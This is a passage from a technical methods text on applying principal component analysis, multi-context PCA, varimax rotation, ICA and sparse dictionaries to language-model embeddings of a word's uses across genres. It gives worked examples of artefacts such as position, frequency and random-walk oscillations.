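Newer models also represent position along particular directions. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state using a few directions from a large learned set. They focused on directions active for more than a tenth of tokens. Some of these tracked the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. Directions for position within the sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while those for position within the whole text occurred throughout the model.

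Among these directions, a pair of opposites consistently reproduced most of the first principal component of all tokens, with a cosine above 0.75. Such directions were generally not easy to interpret and fitted none of the other categories. So the component with the most variance may have no simple name, even when the model represents it consistently.

Position is a particular danger when comparing genres. If novels have shorter sentences than scientific books, "human" will on average appear earlier in a sentence in novels, and a component that tracks position will separate the genres without reflecting any difference in meaning. An analyst can compute the rank correlation of each component's scores with the word's position, the sentence length and the distance to the nearest punctuation mark. Sun and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 to identify position directions. If a component's correlation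 with position exceeds this threshold, the analyst can draw a new sample with matched positions and check whether the component persists.

### Word frequency and the four-book study

*Semantic burstiness* (October 2026) gives the clearest recent example of a frequency component. It uses GloVe vectors, so it analyses the vocabulary of whole books, not word occurrences in context. Without filtering, the first component mainly contrasts words like "the" and "of" with rarer words, so the study removes the 100 most common words in each book and words that occur fewer than five times.

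After this filtering, the first component still separates rare words from common ones in all four books. In *War and Peace*, "gerasim" and "maidservant" are at one pole and "any" and "government" are at the other. In *Ulysses*, "wonderworker" and "dedalus" are at one pole and the same two common words are at the other. The study attributes this component to the geometry of the GloVe vectors rather than to the books.

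The second component is more specific to each book. In each novel, one pole is particular to the book and the other is colloquial, but Darwin's book has no colloquial pole.

| Book | One pole of component 2 | Other pole |
|---|---|---|
| *War and Peace* | regiment, infantry, cavalry | really, yourself, feel |
| *Great Expectations* | river, near, port | really, understand, think |
| *Ulysses* | william, edward, sir | yourself, really, feel |
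| *On the Origin of Species* | northern, islands, sea | innate, infer, judgment |

All four analyses use the same GloVe vectors, so the recurring pole may come from the vectors rather than from a shared style.

When every row is an occurrence of the same word, that word's frequency is constant and can't produce a component, but the frequency of neighbouring words can. Repeating the analysis for several unrelated words, such as "window" and "river", can help identify components that come from the model. If the direction that separates uses of "human" also separates uses of "window", it probably doesn't reflect what writers mean by "human".

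According to the study, small changes in preprocessing can rotate two components whose eigenvalues are close. It is then safer to interpret the plane they span than either component alone. Resampling can show how stable the components are.

Analysts sometimes skip the leading components. *Tracking Temporal Dynamics of Vector Sets with Gaussian Process* (Aida, Ogiso and colleagues, 2025) studied words that had changed meaning between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. It set aside components 1 and 2 as global trends and plotted 3 and 5. "Plane", "record" and "player" had all gained technological senses, but "plane" and "record" spread along component 5, while "player" moved along component 3. Skipping components can be justified, but being free to choose any pair makes it easier to find one that seems meaningful. Analysts should skip a component only if they have measured a correlation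 between it and position, frequency or another nuisance variable.

### Waves without an oscillation

A different artefact appears when the rows follow an order, for example when each row is a word's average vector in one year. Scores on the first component often rise or fall steadily over time, scores on the second rise and then fall, and scores on later components oscillate faster. The rise and fall on the second component can be part of this artefact, so it is not enough to show that a usage came into fashion and then disappeared.

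Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a random walk gives the same picture. In a random walk, each point equals the previous one plus a random step. When the number of dimensions is much larger than the number of steps *n*, and *n* is itself large, the score on component *k* at time *t* is proportional to

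cos(π*kt*/*n*),

and the component explains a share of 6/(π²*k*²) of the variance. That makes 61 percent for the first component, 15 percent for the second and 7 percent for the third. A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

In a space with very many dimensions, the steps of a random walk are almost perpendicular to one another, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between two points on the walk is proportional to the number of steps between them. Every such walk therefore has nearly the same table of distances, which determines the scores up to sign. The first component separates early points from late ones, and the second separates the middle from the two ends. Their scores follow cos *x* and cos 2*x* as *x* increases along the walk, so they form a parabola when plotted against each other, because cos 2*x* = 2cos² *x* − 1. Schmidt's first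 two components for years of publication fit this pattern.

Neuroscientists call these curves phantom oscillations, and Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss them in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* as a case where an intuitive reading of a component misleads. Small differences in timing can produce similar curves. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives the example of many neurons that follow the same bell-shaped curve *z*(*t*), each with its own small delay or lead τ. Since *z*(*t* + τ) ≈ *z*(*t*) + τ*z*′(*t*), the data contain a second pattern shaped like the slope of the first, although there is only one underlying signal. The same could happen if a new sense of a word reached some kinds of text a few years before others.

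Some wave-like components are real. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei and found that the vectors for successive proton numbers formed a helix. They argue that the helix is not an artefact, partly because the components also separate even numbers from odd ones. This is a good argument because smoothness makes the vectors for neighbouring numbers similar, so it can't explain the split.

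Shuffled data are the wrong comparison here. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard*, a LessWrong post about the principal components of random walks, suggests permuting the data and comparing the eigenvalues. But permutation destroys the smoothness that causes the waves, so even a pure random walk would pass as significant. *Monte Carlo SSA*, which tests for oscillations in time series, instead compares them with simulated noise that can itself be smooth. For word usage, a similar test would go as follows:

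1. Average the word's vectors for each year and decompose the averages. Five periods are too few, since they allow only four components.
2. Split each year's sentences into random halves to estimate how much an average varies by chance.
3. Simulate 1,000 random walks over the same number of years. Match the covariance of their steps to that of the observed yearly changes, after subtracting the chance variation, then add chance variation to each simulated average.
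4. Decompose each walk and compare its explained variances and curves with the real ones.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that if a long random walk drifts consistently in one direction, the first component captures the drift and the rest behave like those of a walk without drift. The first component can therefore reflect a lasting change in usage even when the later ones are artefacts.

Changing the time span is another way to check for artefacts. In a random walk, the second component turns at the midpoint of the chosen span. If the curve for 1800 to 1900 turns in 1850, the analyst can drop the years before 1840 and repeat the decomposition. The turn will move to around 1870 if it is an artefact, but should stay near 1850 if it reflects a real reversal in usage.

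## Finding axes that several genres share

An analyst with sentences from several genres can pool them all, analyse each genre separately, or fit one model to all the genres jointly. These approaches can give quite different axes for the same vectors.

### What pooling finds

The covariance matrix of a pooled sample is the average covariance within the genres plus the covariance of the genre averages. Suppose fiction and science supply equal numbers of occurrences, the variance within each genre is 1 in every direction, and the two average vectors lie 6 apart. The gap between the averages adds a variance of *f*(1 − *f*)*d*² = ¼ × 36 = 9, where *f* is one genre's share of the occurrences and *d* is the distance between the averages. The first component therefore has variance 10, of which 9 comes from the gap. Every direction perpendicular to it has variance 1, so the second and later components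 are arbitrary.

The sentences at one end of the first component would come mostly from novels and those at the other end mostly from scientific books, so reading them would reveal little about how usage varies within either genre. This can happen even when the gap between the genres is inconspicuous. With 768 coordinates the total variance is 777, and the first component explains only 1.3 percent of it. More groups can produce more such components, because the averages of *k* groups span up to *k* − 1 dimensions. Differences between the 15 combinations of genre and period in the specification could therefore fill the first 14 components.

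A language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally, contain information about genre. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, ran passages of text through Mistral-7B, averaged the hidden states over each passage, and trained simple classifiers on the averages to predict the type of text. They scored the classifiers by macro F1, which combines precision and recall, weights every text type equally, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The best score was 0.98 for five types (instructions, explanation, speech, narrative and code) and 0.71 for eight types of web text, such as news reports, opinion and personal blogs. The classifiers did worse on a copy of Mistral with random weights, so the result depends partly on what the model learned in training.

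The 0.98 probably overstates how well the method works, because a version of Mistral wrote those passages, in response to prompts designed to produce different types of text. The study also averaged over whole passages, so it doesn't show how well genre can be identified from a single word's hidden state. Genre can also be identifiable from embeddings without being a main source of variation in them. In a two-dimensional map of the web texts, made with a different model's embeddings, the eight categories overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart.

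Embeddings of whole documents give more direct evidence about pooling. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) clustered summaries of US congressional bills together with senators' tweets, and some clusters came mostly from one source. When they pooled German and French summaries of Swiss court cases, the first principal component separated the two languages almost completely.

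The effect depends on the embedding model. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the linear difference between sources lies along the leading components. For summaries of US Supreme Court cases from two sources, the first component captured 98 percent of it with one model and 5 percent with another. They studied languages and sources, not genres, but a similar check is easy for two genres. The share of a component's variance that comes from the gap between the genres is the squared difference between their average scores, multiplied by *f*(1 − *f*) and divided by the component's eigenvalue. In the example above, that share is 90 percent.

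### Removing the genre averages

Subtracting each genre's average removes the gap between genres. It also weakens any usage axis on which the genres have different averages, though often not by much. Suppose a word has two senses whose vectors lie a distance *D* apart, and one sense makes up 80 percent of its uses in science and 20 percent in fiction. If the pooled data contain equally many uses from each genre, the senses contribute a variance of 0.25*D*². After centring by genre, they contribute 0.8 × 0.2 × *D*² = 0.16*D*².

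Fan and colleagues used a stronger method called linear concept erasure, which projects the vectors so that no linear classifier can recover the source. It worked very well for search. In one multilingual collection, the share of documents whose counterpart was the first result rose from 0.18 to 0.83. The method is riskier for studying usage, because if the genre averages in the example differ only along the line between the two senses, erasure can remove that whole axis, making the senses indistinguishable.

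Genres can still differ when their averages are equal. Kiepura and colleagues applied erasure to Swiss court summaries in three languages and then tried to recover the language. They scored classifiers by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear classifiers scored 0.577, but small neural networks scored 0.923. A nonlinear classifier can use, for example, differences in how spread out the groups are along certain directions. A joint analysis of several genres also works with such differences in spread.

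### Two genres with the same axes

Two differences in usage may well be related, so we have no reason to expect their axes to be perpendicular. Suppose a word's vectors have only two coordinates and both genres vary along the axes (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, which are 45 degrees apart. The axes have different weights in each genre. An axis *a* with weight *b* adds *baa*ᵀ to the covariance matrix.

| Genre | Weight of (1, 0) | Weight of (1, 1)/√2 | Rows of the covariance matrix |
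|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 4 | 2 | (5, 1) and (1, 1) |
| Science | 1 | 6 | (4, 3) and (3, 3) |

Principal component analysis gives a first component at 13 degrees from (1, 0) for fiction alone and at 40 degrees for science alone. Both fall between the true axes, which are at 0 and 45 degrees. The science component is close to the second axis because that axis dominates the genre. The second components match neither true axis, because the method forces them to be perpendicular to the first.

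The genres share two axes, but an analyst would normally check for a shared component by comparing the two directions, which gives a wrong answer here. Their cosine is 0.89, so the analyst would count them as one shared component with a threshold of 0.85 and as two different components with a threshold of 0.9.

If we centre each genre on its own average and pool equal samples, the pooled covariance matrix is the average of the genres' covariance matrices, with rows (4.5, 2) and (2, 2). Its first component is at 29 degrees, which matches neither axis.

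The two matrices together determine the axes. Call the fiction matrix Σ₁ and the science matrix Σ₂. Multiplying Σ₁ by the inverse of Σ₂ gives a matrix with rows (4, −11/3) and (0, 1/3). This matrix maps (1, 0) to (4, 0) and (1, 1) to (1/3, 1/3), so the shared axes (1, 0) and (1, 1) are its eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 4 and 1/3.

This is no coincidence. Let *A* be the matrix whose columns are the axes, and let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be diagonal matrices of the weights. Then Σ₁ = *AB*₁*A*ᵀ and Σ₂ = *AB*₂*A*ᵀ, so

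Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹ = *AB*₁*B*₂⁻¹*A*⁻¹.

The eigenvectors of this product are the columns of *A*. Each eigenvalue is an axis's weight in fiction divided by its weight in science, here 4/1 and 2/6.

### Weights and scores when axes are not perpendicular

The variance along an axis is no longer the same as its weight, because the other axis partly points the same way and adds to it. The axis (1, 0) has weight 4 in fiction and 1 in science, but the variance along it is 5 in fiction and 4 in science. The weights in a genre add up to its total variance, so (1, 0) accounts for 4/6 of the variation in fiction and only 1/7 in science, even though the variances along it make it look about equally important in both.

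Scores need a similar correction. An occurrence at (3, 1), measured from its genre's average, is 2 steps along the first axis plus √2 steps along the second. Its score on the first axis should therefore be 2, although its dot product with that axis is 3. In general, an occurrence at (*x*, *y*) scores *x* − *y* on the first axis and √2*y* on the second. In both genres, these scores are uncorrelated, while the dot products are correlated.

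The highest-scoring sentences on the first axis are those with the largest *x* − *y*, so they depend on where the second axis lies. If an analyst fitted only the first axis, the score would be *x*, and different sentences could appear at the poles. Adding or dropping one axis can therefore change which sentences the analyst reads to name the others.

### The joint model

Multi-context principal component analysis, which Wang and colleagues introduced in January 2026, extends the two-genre calculation to any number of groups. It models the covariance matrix of group *i* as

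Σᵢ = *AB*ᵢ*A*ᵀ.

*A* has *p* rows and *r* columns, and each column is an axis of length 1. *B*ᵢ is a diagonal matrix of the axes' non-negative weights in group *i*, which the paper calls "context loadings". An axis can have a high weight in every group, in one group, or in any subset, and the analyst doesn't have to specify in advance which axes belong to which groups.

The analyst must know which group each occurrence belongs to. The model also assumes that the axes point in exactly the same directions in every group, with only the weights changing, and that scores on different axes are uncorrelated within each group. If a language model represents the same distinction in slightly different directions in novels and in scientific books, the fitted axis may be a compromise between the two.

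Two genres may be too few to test these assumptions. Two 2 × 2 covariance matrices contain six distinct numbers, and the model has six free parameters, so it fits perfectly whether or not the genres share axes. The fit is also perfect in higher dimensions if there are as many axes as coordinates and both matrices are invertible. With three genres and 2 × 2 matrices, there are nine numbers and eight parameters, so the model can fail to fit the data.

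With fewer axes than coordinates, the model is much more restrictive. The covariance matrices of the 15 groups in the specification have about 4.4 million distinct entries in total, while a model with ten axes has *r*(*p* + *k* − 1) = 10 × (768 + 15 − 1) = 7,820 parameters. One way to check the fit is to set aside some books, compute the scores of their sentences, and see whether the scores on different axes are uncorrelated within each group.

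Like ordinary principal component analysis, the method ignores averages, but it can detect changes that averages miss. Wang and colleagues also applied it to lung cancer, treating each patient as a group and each tumour cell as an observation. One axis had a higher weight in patients with more advanced cancer, although the patients' average positions on it did not predict the stage. The cells had become more varied along that axis without shifting towards either end. Writers' uses of a word could also become more varied without shifting on average.

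### How the algorithm finds the axes

The central idea is easiest to see in the two-genre example. For most vectors *v*, multiplying the two covariance matrices by *v* gives products that point in different directions. For *v* = (0, 1), however, fiction gives (1, 1) and science gives (3, 3), which both point along the second shared axis. Their lengths are in the ratio 1 to 3, the same as the weights 2 and 6. For *v* = (1, −1), the products are (4, 0) and (1, 0), which both point along the first axis, and their lengths match the ratio of its weights, 4 to 1. Only these two vectors and their multiples give parallel products.

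This is because each of these vectors is perpendicular to one of the axes, so multiplying by it removes that axis from both matrices and leaves only the other. With more axes, a suitable *v* is perpendicular to all but one.

Real covariance matrices contain noise, so the products are never exactly parallel. The algorithm looks for the closest match:

1. Centre each group on its own average and compute its covariance matrix.
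2. Place the *k* matrices side by side to form one matrix with *p* rows and *pk* columns. Use a singular value decomposition to keep its *r* strongest patterns and discard the rest as noise.
3. Start from a random direction and a random set of weights. Improve them step by step until they lie as close as possible to the space spanned by those patterns. The result is one axis.
4. Remove that axis and repeat until there are *r* axes.
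5. Discard the provisional weights, which can be negative. Compute new ones by least squares, with the condition that none is below zero.

Finding axes one at a time doesn't work for such problems in general, because the best single term may not be part of the full solution. *Multi-subspace power method for decomposing partially symmetric tensors* (Wang, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) solves this by changing the basis before the search. In the new basis, without noise, every true axis reaches the highest possible value of the quantity the search maximises, so the search can identify each axis independently of the others.

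### When the answer is unique

Wang and colleagues prove that the axes are unique, apart from their signs and order, if they are linearly independent and no two have proportional weights. They also show that if two axes do have proportional weights, a different pair fits equally well.

If the weights in science were 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 6, science's covariance matrix would be half of fiction's, and Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹ would double every vector. Every direction would then be an eigenvector, so the calculation would give no information about the axes.

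The method can therefore separate two axes only if their relative importance differs between genres. This is a problem when searching for axes that all genres share, because the method can't separate two axes that each have the same weight in every genre. Grammatical role and position in the sentence might be such a pair. The method could still find the plane they span, but the two axes within it would be arbitrary. When the weights of two axes are nearly proportional across genres, a small sampling error could rotate the axes a lot, so it is worth computing the cosine similarity between the weights of every pair of axes.

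### Choosing the number of axes

A scree plot of the singular values from step 2 suggests a range for *r*. For each value in that range, Wang and colleagues run the algorithm several times from different random starts, match up the axes from pairs of runs, and average the absolute cosines between the matched axes. They choose the largest *r* for which the runs still produce similar axes. In one test, they required the average over five pairs of runs to exceed 0.8.

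Agreement between random starts shows that the search is reliable, but gives little information about the sample. Two runs on the same sentences can agree perfectly on an axis that comes from a single long book. Wang and colleagues also repeated their analysis of 10,509 tumours on random subsets of 9,000. They tried between 20 and 50 axes, compared the axes and the weights, and settled on 30. An analyst of texts should leave out whole books instead of random sentences, because removing random sentences keeps nearly every book in every subset.

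### Simulations and sample size

Wang and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 50 groups, 100 variables and 60 axes that were not perpendicular. They drew 1,000 observations per group, repeated the experiment 40 times and compared 13 methods by the average cosine between the true axes and the recovered ones. Three methods were consistently accurate, and neither pooled nor separate principal component analysis was among them. Multi-context analysis was the fastest of the three, and the other two took about 30 and 300 times as long.

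These conditions were favourable because the data followed the model exactly, the algorithm received the correct number of axes, and only about a fifth of the weights were above zero, so proportional weights were very unlikely. A second test used images of handwritten digits on backgrounds of grass or clouds. One group had only backgrounds, another also had the digits 0 and 2, and another had 1 and 2. The method recovered recognisable digits and gave weight to the 2 in both groups that contained it. Of the other methods tested, only nonlinear least squares also recovered clear digits.

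In the tumour data, one of the 30 axes had a high weight only in thyroid and pancreatic cancer, and it identified a subgroup of pancreatic patients who survived longer. The algorithm had no information about survival, so this result provides some evidence from outside the model. But 30 axes and 30 cancer types allow many comparisons, so a single striking result is only limited evidence.

Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error, which holds only if the axes are nearly perpendicular. The bound grows with √(*pk*/*N*), where *N* is the number of observations per group. In the specification, *p* = 768, *k* = 15 and *N* = 400, so the square root is about 5.4. A cosine can't be wrong by more than 2, so the bound guarantees nothing here. It may be too loose, since the method still worked in simulations where the square root was 2.2.

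The analyst can reduce the noise by first using ordinary principal component analysis to cut the 768 coordinates to, for example, 50, as Wang and colleagues did with larger numbers for gene data. Merging the periods also helps, since it leaves three genres with 2,000 sentences each and lowers the square root to 0.27. However, cutting coordinates may discard an axis that matters in only one group, and having only three groups makes the weights of two axes more likely to be nearly proportional. An axis that appears with both 3 and 15 groups is more believable than one that appears only with a particular setting.

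### Methods that answer related questions

Several other methods compare covariance matrices. The table gives the direction each would rank first in the two-genre example, measured as an angle from (1, 0).

| Method | Question it answers | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate principal components | Along which direction does each genre vary most? | 13° in fiction, 40° in science |
| Pooled components, centred by genre | Along which direction do the genres vary most on average? | 29° |
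| Common principal components | Do the genres have the same perpendicular axes, with different variances? | No exact solution |
| Contrastive principal components | Along which direction does fiction vary a lot and science little? | Between 13° and −50°, depending on a setting |
| Multi-context components | Which axes, perpendicular or not, make up the variation in all genres, and with what weights? | 0° and 45° |

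Common principal components is the oldest joint method. According to *A hierarchical eigenmodel for pooled covariance estimation* (2008), Bernhard Flury developed the model in 1984, and later versions allow groups to share only some of the axes. Because the axes must be perpendicular, an exact solution exists only if the covariance matrices give the same product when multiplied in either order. The matrices in the example don't, since Σ₁Σ₂ has rows (23, 18) and (7, 6), while Σ₂Σ₁ has rows (23, 7) and (18, 6).

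The standard algorithm for this model repeatedly rotates pairs of axes, and 768 coordinates have 294,528 pairs. Browne and McNicholas (2013), in *Estimating Common Principal Components in High Dimensions*, cite a finding that the algorithm is slow with more than five dimensions. A faster version finds the axes one after another. But *Cross-study analyses of microbial abundance using generalized common factor methods* (2023) points out that this version doesn't solve the original problem if the variances along the axes don't decrease in the same order in every group. The order is likely to differ when some axes matter more in one genre than in another.

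Contrastive principal component analysis is designed for two groups that play different roles. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, describe a target group, such as cancer patients, and a background group, such as healthy people. The method takes the leading eigenvector of

Σ₁ − αΣ₂,

where α sets how strongly to penalise variance in the background. With fiction as the target, α = 0 gives fiction's own first component at 13 degrees. As α grows, the direction turns towards −50 degrees, where science varies least. At α = 1/3 it is exactly (1, 0), because subtracting a third of science's weight of 6 cancels fiction's weight of 2 on the other axis. An analyst would have to know the answer to choose this value, and with more axes a single α usually can't cancel all the unwanted ones.

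A poorly chosen α can produce clear clusters that reflect the wrong feature. In *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, Fermino de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared photographs of happy and angry faces with neutral photographs of the same people. Contrastive PCA separated the two expressions when α was 1.7. The clusters were cleaner when α was 0.2, but they reflected skin colour, which was the same in both sets of photographs.

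Their alternative avoids α by maximising a ratio, such as the variance in fiction divided by the variance in science. *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II* (Jackson, Carilli and Pachter, 2026) describes such problems as generalised eigenvalue problems, which standard software can solve. In the example, the largest ratio is 4, which is also the first eigenvalue of Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹, but the direction is (1, −1) rather than (1, 0). This direction gives the correct scores on the first axis, and multiplying it by either covariance matrix recovers the axis itself, up to length.

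*Multi-study Factor Analysis* (2016) describes a method that jointly estimates factors common to all studies and factors specific to each one. With genres as the studies, it is useful for finding differences in usage that recur in every genre. It is less suitable for an axis that fiction and science share but newspapers lack. Multi-context analysis can represent such an axis by giving newspapers a weight of zero.

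## Choosing between variance, independence and sparsity

Multi-context analysis can only separate axes whose relative weights differ between groups. Within a single genre there are no groups to compare, so the analyst needs another way to choose the axes. Principal component analysis chooses them by variance. This works well for finding a subspace that contains most of the variation, but the individual axes inside it are often uninterpretable.

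### How components mix features

Suppose the uses of "human" in a set of novels vary in two features, whether the sentence is about the body and whether it is dialogue. Each feature has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.1. The covariance matrix has rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1.1 and 0.9, and its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The first component is therefore the sum of the two features, and the second is their difference.

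The first component contrasts dialogue about bodies with narration about other things, and the second contrasts narration about bodies with dialogue about other things. Neither component has a simple name, although together they contain both features exactly. Each feature has an absolute correlation of 0.74 with the first component and 0.67 with the second.

A correlation of 0.001 would produce the same two components, because the mixing comes from the equal variances. If the body feature had variance 2 and the correlation stayed at 0.1, the first component would lie only about 8 degrees from that feature. Mixing is therefore most likely among components with similar eigenvalues, often all but the first few.

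The covariance matrix alone can't undo the mixing. Once the analyst rescales both components to variance 1, every pair of perpendicular axes in the plane gives uncorrelated scores with variance 1. To choose one pair, a method has to use other information, such as the shape of the distribution of scores.

### Rare usages and even splits

Kurtosis, one measure of a distribution's shape, is the average fourth power of the scores after rescaling them to mean 0 and variance 1. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a distribution with many scores near zero and a few very large ones has a higher value. Skewness is the average third power of the rescaled scores, which is zero for a symmetric distribution.

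The table assumes that a usage is either present or absent and that its presence shifts a word's vector by a distance *d*.

| Share of sentences with the usage | Variance | Kurtosis | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010*d*² | 98.0 | 9.8 |
| 5% | 0.048*d*² | 18.1 | 4.1 |
| 21% | 0.166*d*² | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.250*d*² | 1.0 | 0 |

Choosing axes by variance favours usages that split a word's occurrences evenly, while choosing by kurtosis favours rare ones. A usage that makes up 21 percent of occurrences has the same kurtosis as a normal distribution, so kurtosis can't distinguish it from noise.

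Mixing features brings the kurtosis closer to 3. Suppose two independent features both have a kurtosis of 3 + κ. A direction at an angle θ from one of them has a kurtosis of

3 + κ(cos⁴ θ + sin⁴ θ).

Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) is half as large along the sum of the two features, at 45 degrees, than along either feature alone. For two usages that each occur in 5 percent of sentences, it drops from about 15 to 7.5. A search for the direction with the highest kurtosis therefore finds the individual features rather than their sum.

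### Rotation towards simple structure

Factor analysts have long rotated their factors to make them easier to interpret. *Principal Component Analysis versus Factor Analysis* (2021) describes varimax, Kaiser's procedure, as probably the most popular method. Varimax aims for "simple structure", in which each factor has a few large loadings (the weights that connect measured variables to the factor) and many close to zero.

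In a questionnaire, each loading belongs to a question, so a factor with few large loadings is easy to name. The coordinates of a hidden state have no such meaning, so it makes more sense to apply varimax to the scores. The aim is then for each sentence to have large scores on only a few axes:

1. Keep the first *r* components and divide each one's scores by their standard deviation.
2. Take two components and rotate them within their plane by the angle that most increases the variance of the squared scores.
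3. If no angle increases it, leave the pair alone. Go through all pairs repeatedly until none improves.

For scores with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of the squares is the kurtosis minus 1, so this procedure maximises the total kurtosis.

*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) proves that, for a broad class of models, principal component analysis finds the subspace of the underlying factors and varimax then finds the factors themselves. Statisticians had traditionally regarded the choice of rotation as arbitrary, since every rotation fits the data equally well. The proof's main condition is that the factors have a kurtosis above 3, which is true of sparse factors but not of a usage that appears in half of all sentences.

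*Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (Han, 2022) gives a sample size sufficient for varimax to recover the rotation. This size grows roughly with the square of the number of factors when the kurtosis is fixed, and also rises as the kurtosis approaches 3. Rotating 100 components of a few thousand sentences is therefore risky.

*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) notes that a varimax rotation preserves distances and total variance. It also notes that the varimax criterion is not convex, so the search can stop short of the best solution and is worth repeating from several starting points. A related method, promax, drops the requirement that the axes be perpendicular. It builds a target with simple structure from the varimax result, then fits oblique axes to that target.

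### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis, or ICA, comes from audio processing. If several microphones record several speakers, each recording is a different mixture of the voices, and the algorithm tries to recover the individual voices. Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, give the steps:

1. Optionally, reduce the number of dimensions with principal component analysis.
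2. Centre the data and whiten them, which means giving every component a variance of 1.
3. Search for the directions in which the scores look least like a normal distribution.

In the worked example with seven sentences, the first component has variance 6 and the second has variance 1. Whitening reduces sentence A's first score from 3.13 to 3.13/√6 = 1.28 and leaves its second score at 0.45. After whitening, the variance is the same in every direction.

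The third step relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a normal distribution than the variables themselves. Varimax on whitened scores is a version of the same search, with kurtosis as the measure of non-normality. The common FastICA algorithm usually replaces the fourth power in kurtosis with the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, which grows much more slowly, so a few extreme scores have less influence.

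Real features are rarely independent, but small correlations barely limit how well ICA can recover them. ICA produces uncorrelated scores, so it can't exactly recover the body and dialogue features, which have a correlation of 0.1. Uncorrelated scores could still have a correlation of 0.999 with each feature, compared with 0.74 for the best principal component.

A lack of data is a more serious problem. After whitening to *p* dimensions, the average squared length of an occurrence is about *p*. The direction that points at one occurrence gives it a score of about √*p*, so this occurrence alone contributes about *p*²/*n* to the kurtosis. With *n* = 6,000 occurrences and *p* = 768 dimensions, that is 98, so a single sentence could make a component look excellent. With 50 dimensions the contribution is only 0.4, so the optional reduction in step 1 is essential for a sample of this size.

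ICA returns as many components as the analyst requests. If there are fewer real sources, some components contain only noise. The results also vary slightly from run to run. Musil and Mareček report that for word embeddings, only one pole of a component is usually interpretable. The other pole indicates that the feature is absent, so a component usually doesn't contrast two usages.

Musil and Mareček applied ICA to Llama 3 vectors for 250,000 different words, after reducing the vectors to 512 or 1,024 dimensions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they found more than 20 components for particular languages, more than 15 for types of geographical object, and more than 40 related to computer code. These components separate different words, so an analyst who wants to separate the uses of one word has to fit ICA to the occurrences of that word.

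### ICALens

Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that researchers have underestimated ICA because standard implementations often fail on language-model data. They developed a procedure called ICALens and tested it on three small models: Qwen 3.5 2B Base, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. They fitted ICA to each layer separately, using one million hidden states from varied texts each time.

ICALens makes three changes to the standard FastICA algorithm. First, it normalises the length of each hidden state so that a few very long vectors don't dominate. Second, it relaxes the stopping rule, which normally requires every component to have stopped moving. ICALens also accepts a solution in which about 95 percent have stopped, and flags the rest as unstable. Third, if a layer still doesn't meet this rule, ICALens halves the number of components and tries again.

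Standard FastICA converged on only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Length normalisation raised this to 8, and adding the relaxed rule raised it to 10. But convergence is weak evidence that the components are real. With normalisation, FastICA converged on 9 layers even with a sample of 1,000 hidden states, where a single hidden state can contribute 768²/1000, or about 590, to the kurtosis.

Liu and Han then ran a sparse probing benchmark, which tests whether a few components are enough to recognise a concept. For a concept such as "world news", from one of the eight datasets, the benchmark averages each component's activation over each article, ranks the components by how much their averages differ between world news and other articles, and trains a linear classifier on the top *k*. Since both poles of a component can be informative, Liu and Han entered each pole as a separate feature. ICA consistently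 beat principal component analysis on all three models and was competitive with much larger sparse autoencoders. ICA also did well in interventions on a few components at a time.

This is good evidence that, in those models, non-normality is a better guide to concepts than variance. However, the benchmark classifies whole texts and uses labels to choose the components, so it doesn't test whether the first few components of a single word's occurrences are easy to interpret.

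ICA may also favour local patterns. Liu and Han measured how many tokens, counting back from the target, are needed to activate each component. Components with higher kurtosis needed fewer, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Many of the clearest components therefore respond to a particular word or short phrase. Applied to "human", ICA might find the phrase "human being" more easily than a difference in tone that develops over a paragraph.

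### Dictionaries with more features than dimensions

Rotation and ICA can't return more axes than there are dimensions. Suppose three rare usages shift a word's vector in three different directions within the same plane. Two axes can match at most two of those directions. A sparse dictionary can include all three, because it assumes that each sentence contains only a few of the possible features.

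The dictionary is a matrix Φ whose columns are the feature directions. It represents each hidden state *x* as

*x* = Φα + ε,

where α contains the activations of the features and ε is a small error. Most activations are zero, and in non-negative sparse coding none are negative. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the dictionary fixed and choose the activations of each hidden state to minimise ½‖*x* − Φα‖² + λΣα.
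2. Hold the activations fixed and adjust the feature directions to reduce the error, without letting any of them become longer than 1.

The penalty λ sets weak activations to zero, but it also makes strong ones too small. With a single feature of length 1, the best activation is the feature's dot product with the hidden state, minus λ, or zero if that would be negative. If λ is 0.27, a dot product of 0.2 gives an activation of zero, and a dot product of 2 gives 1.73.

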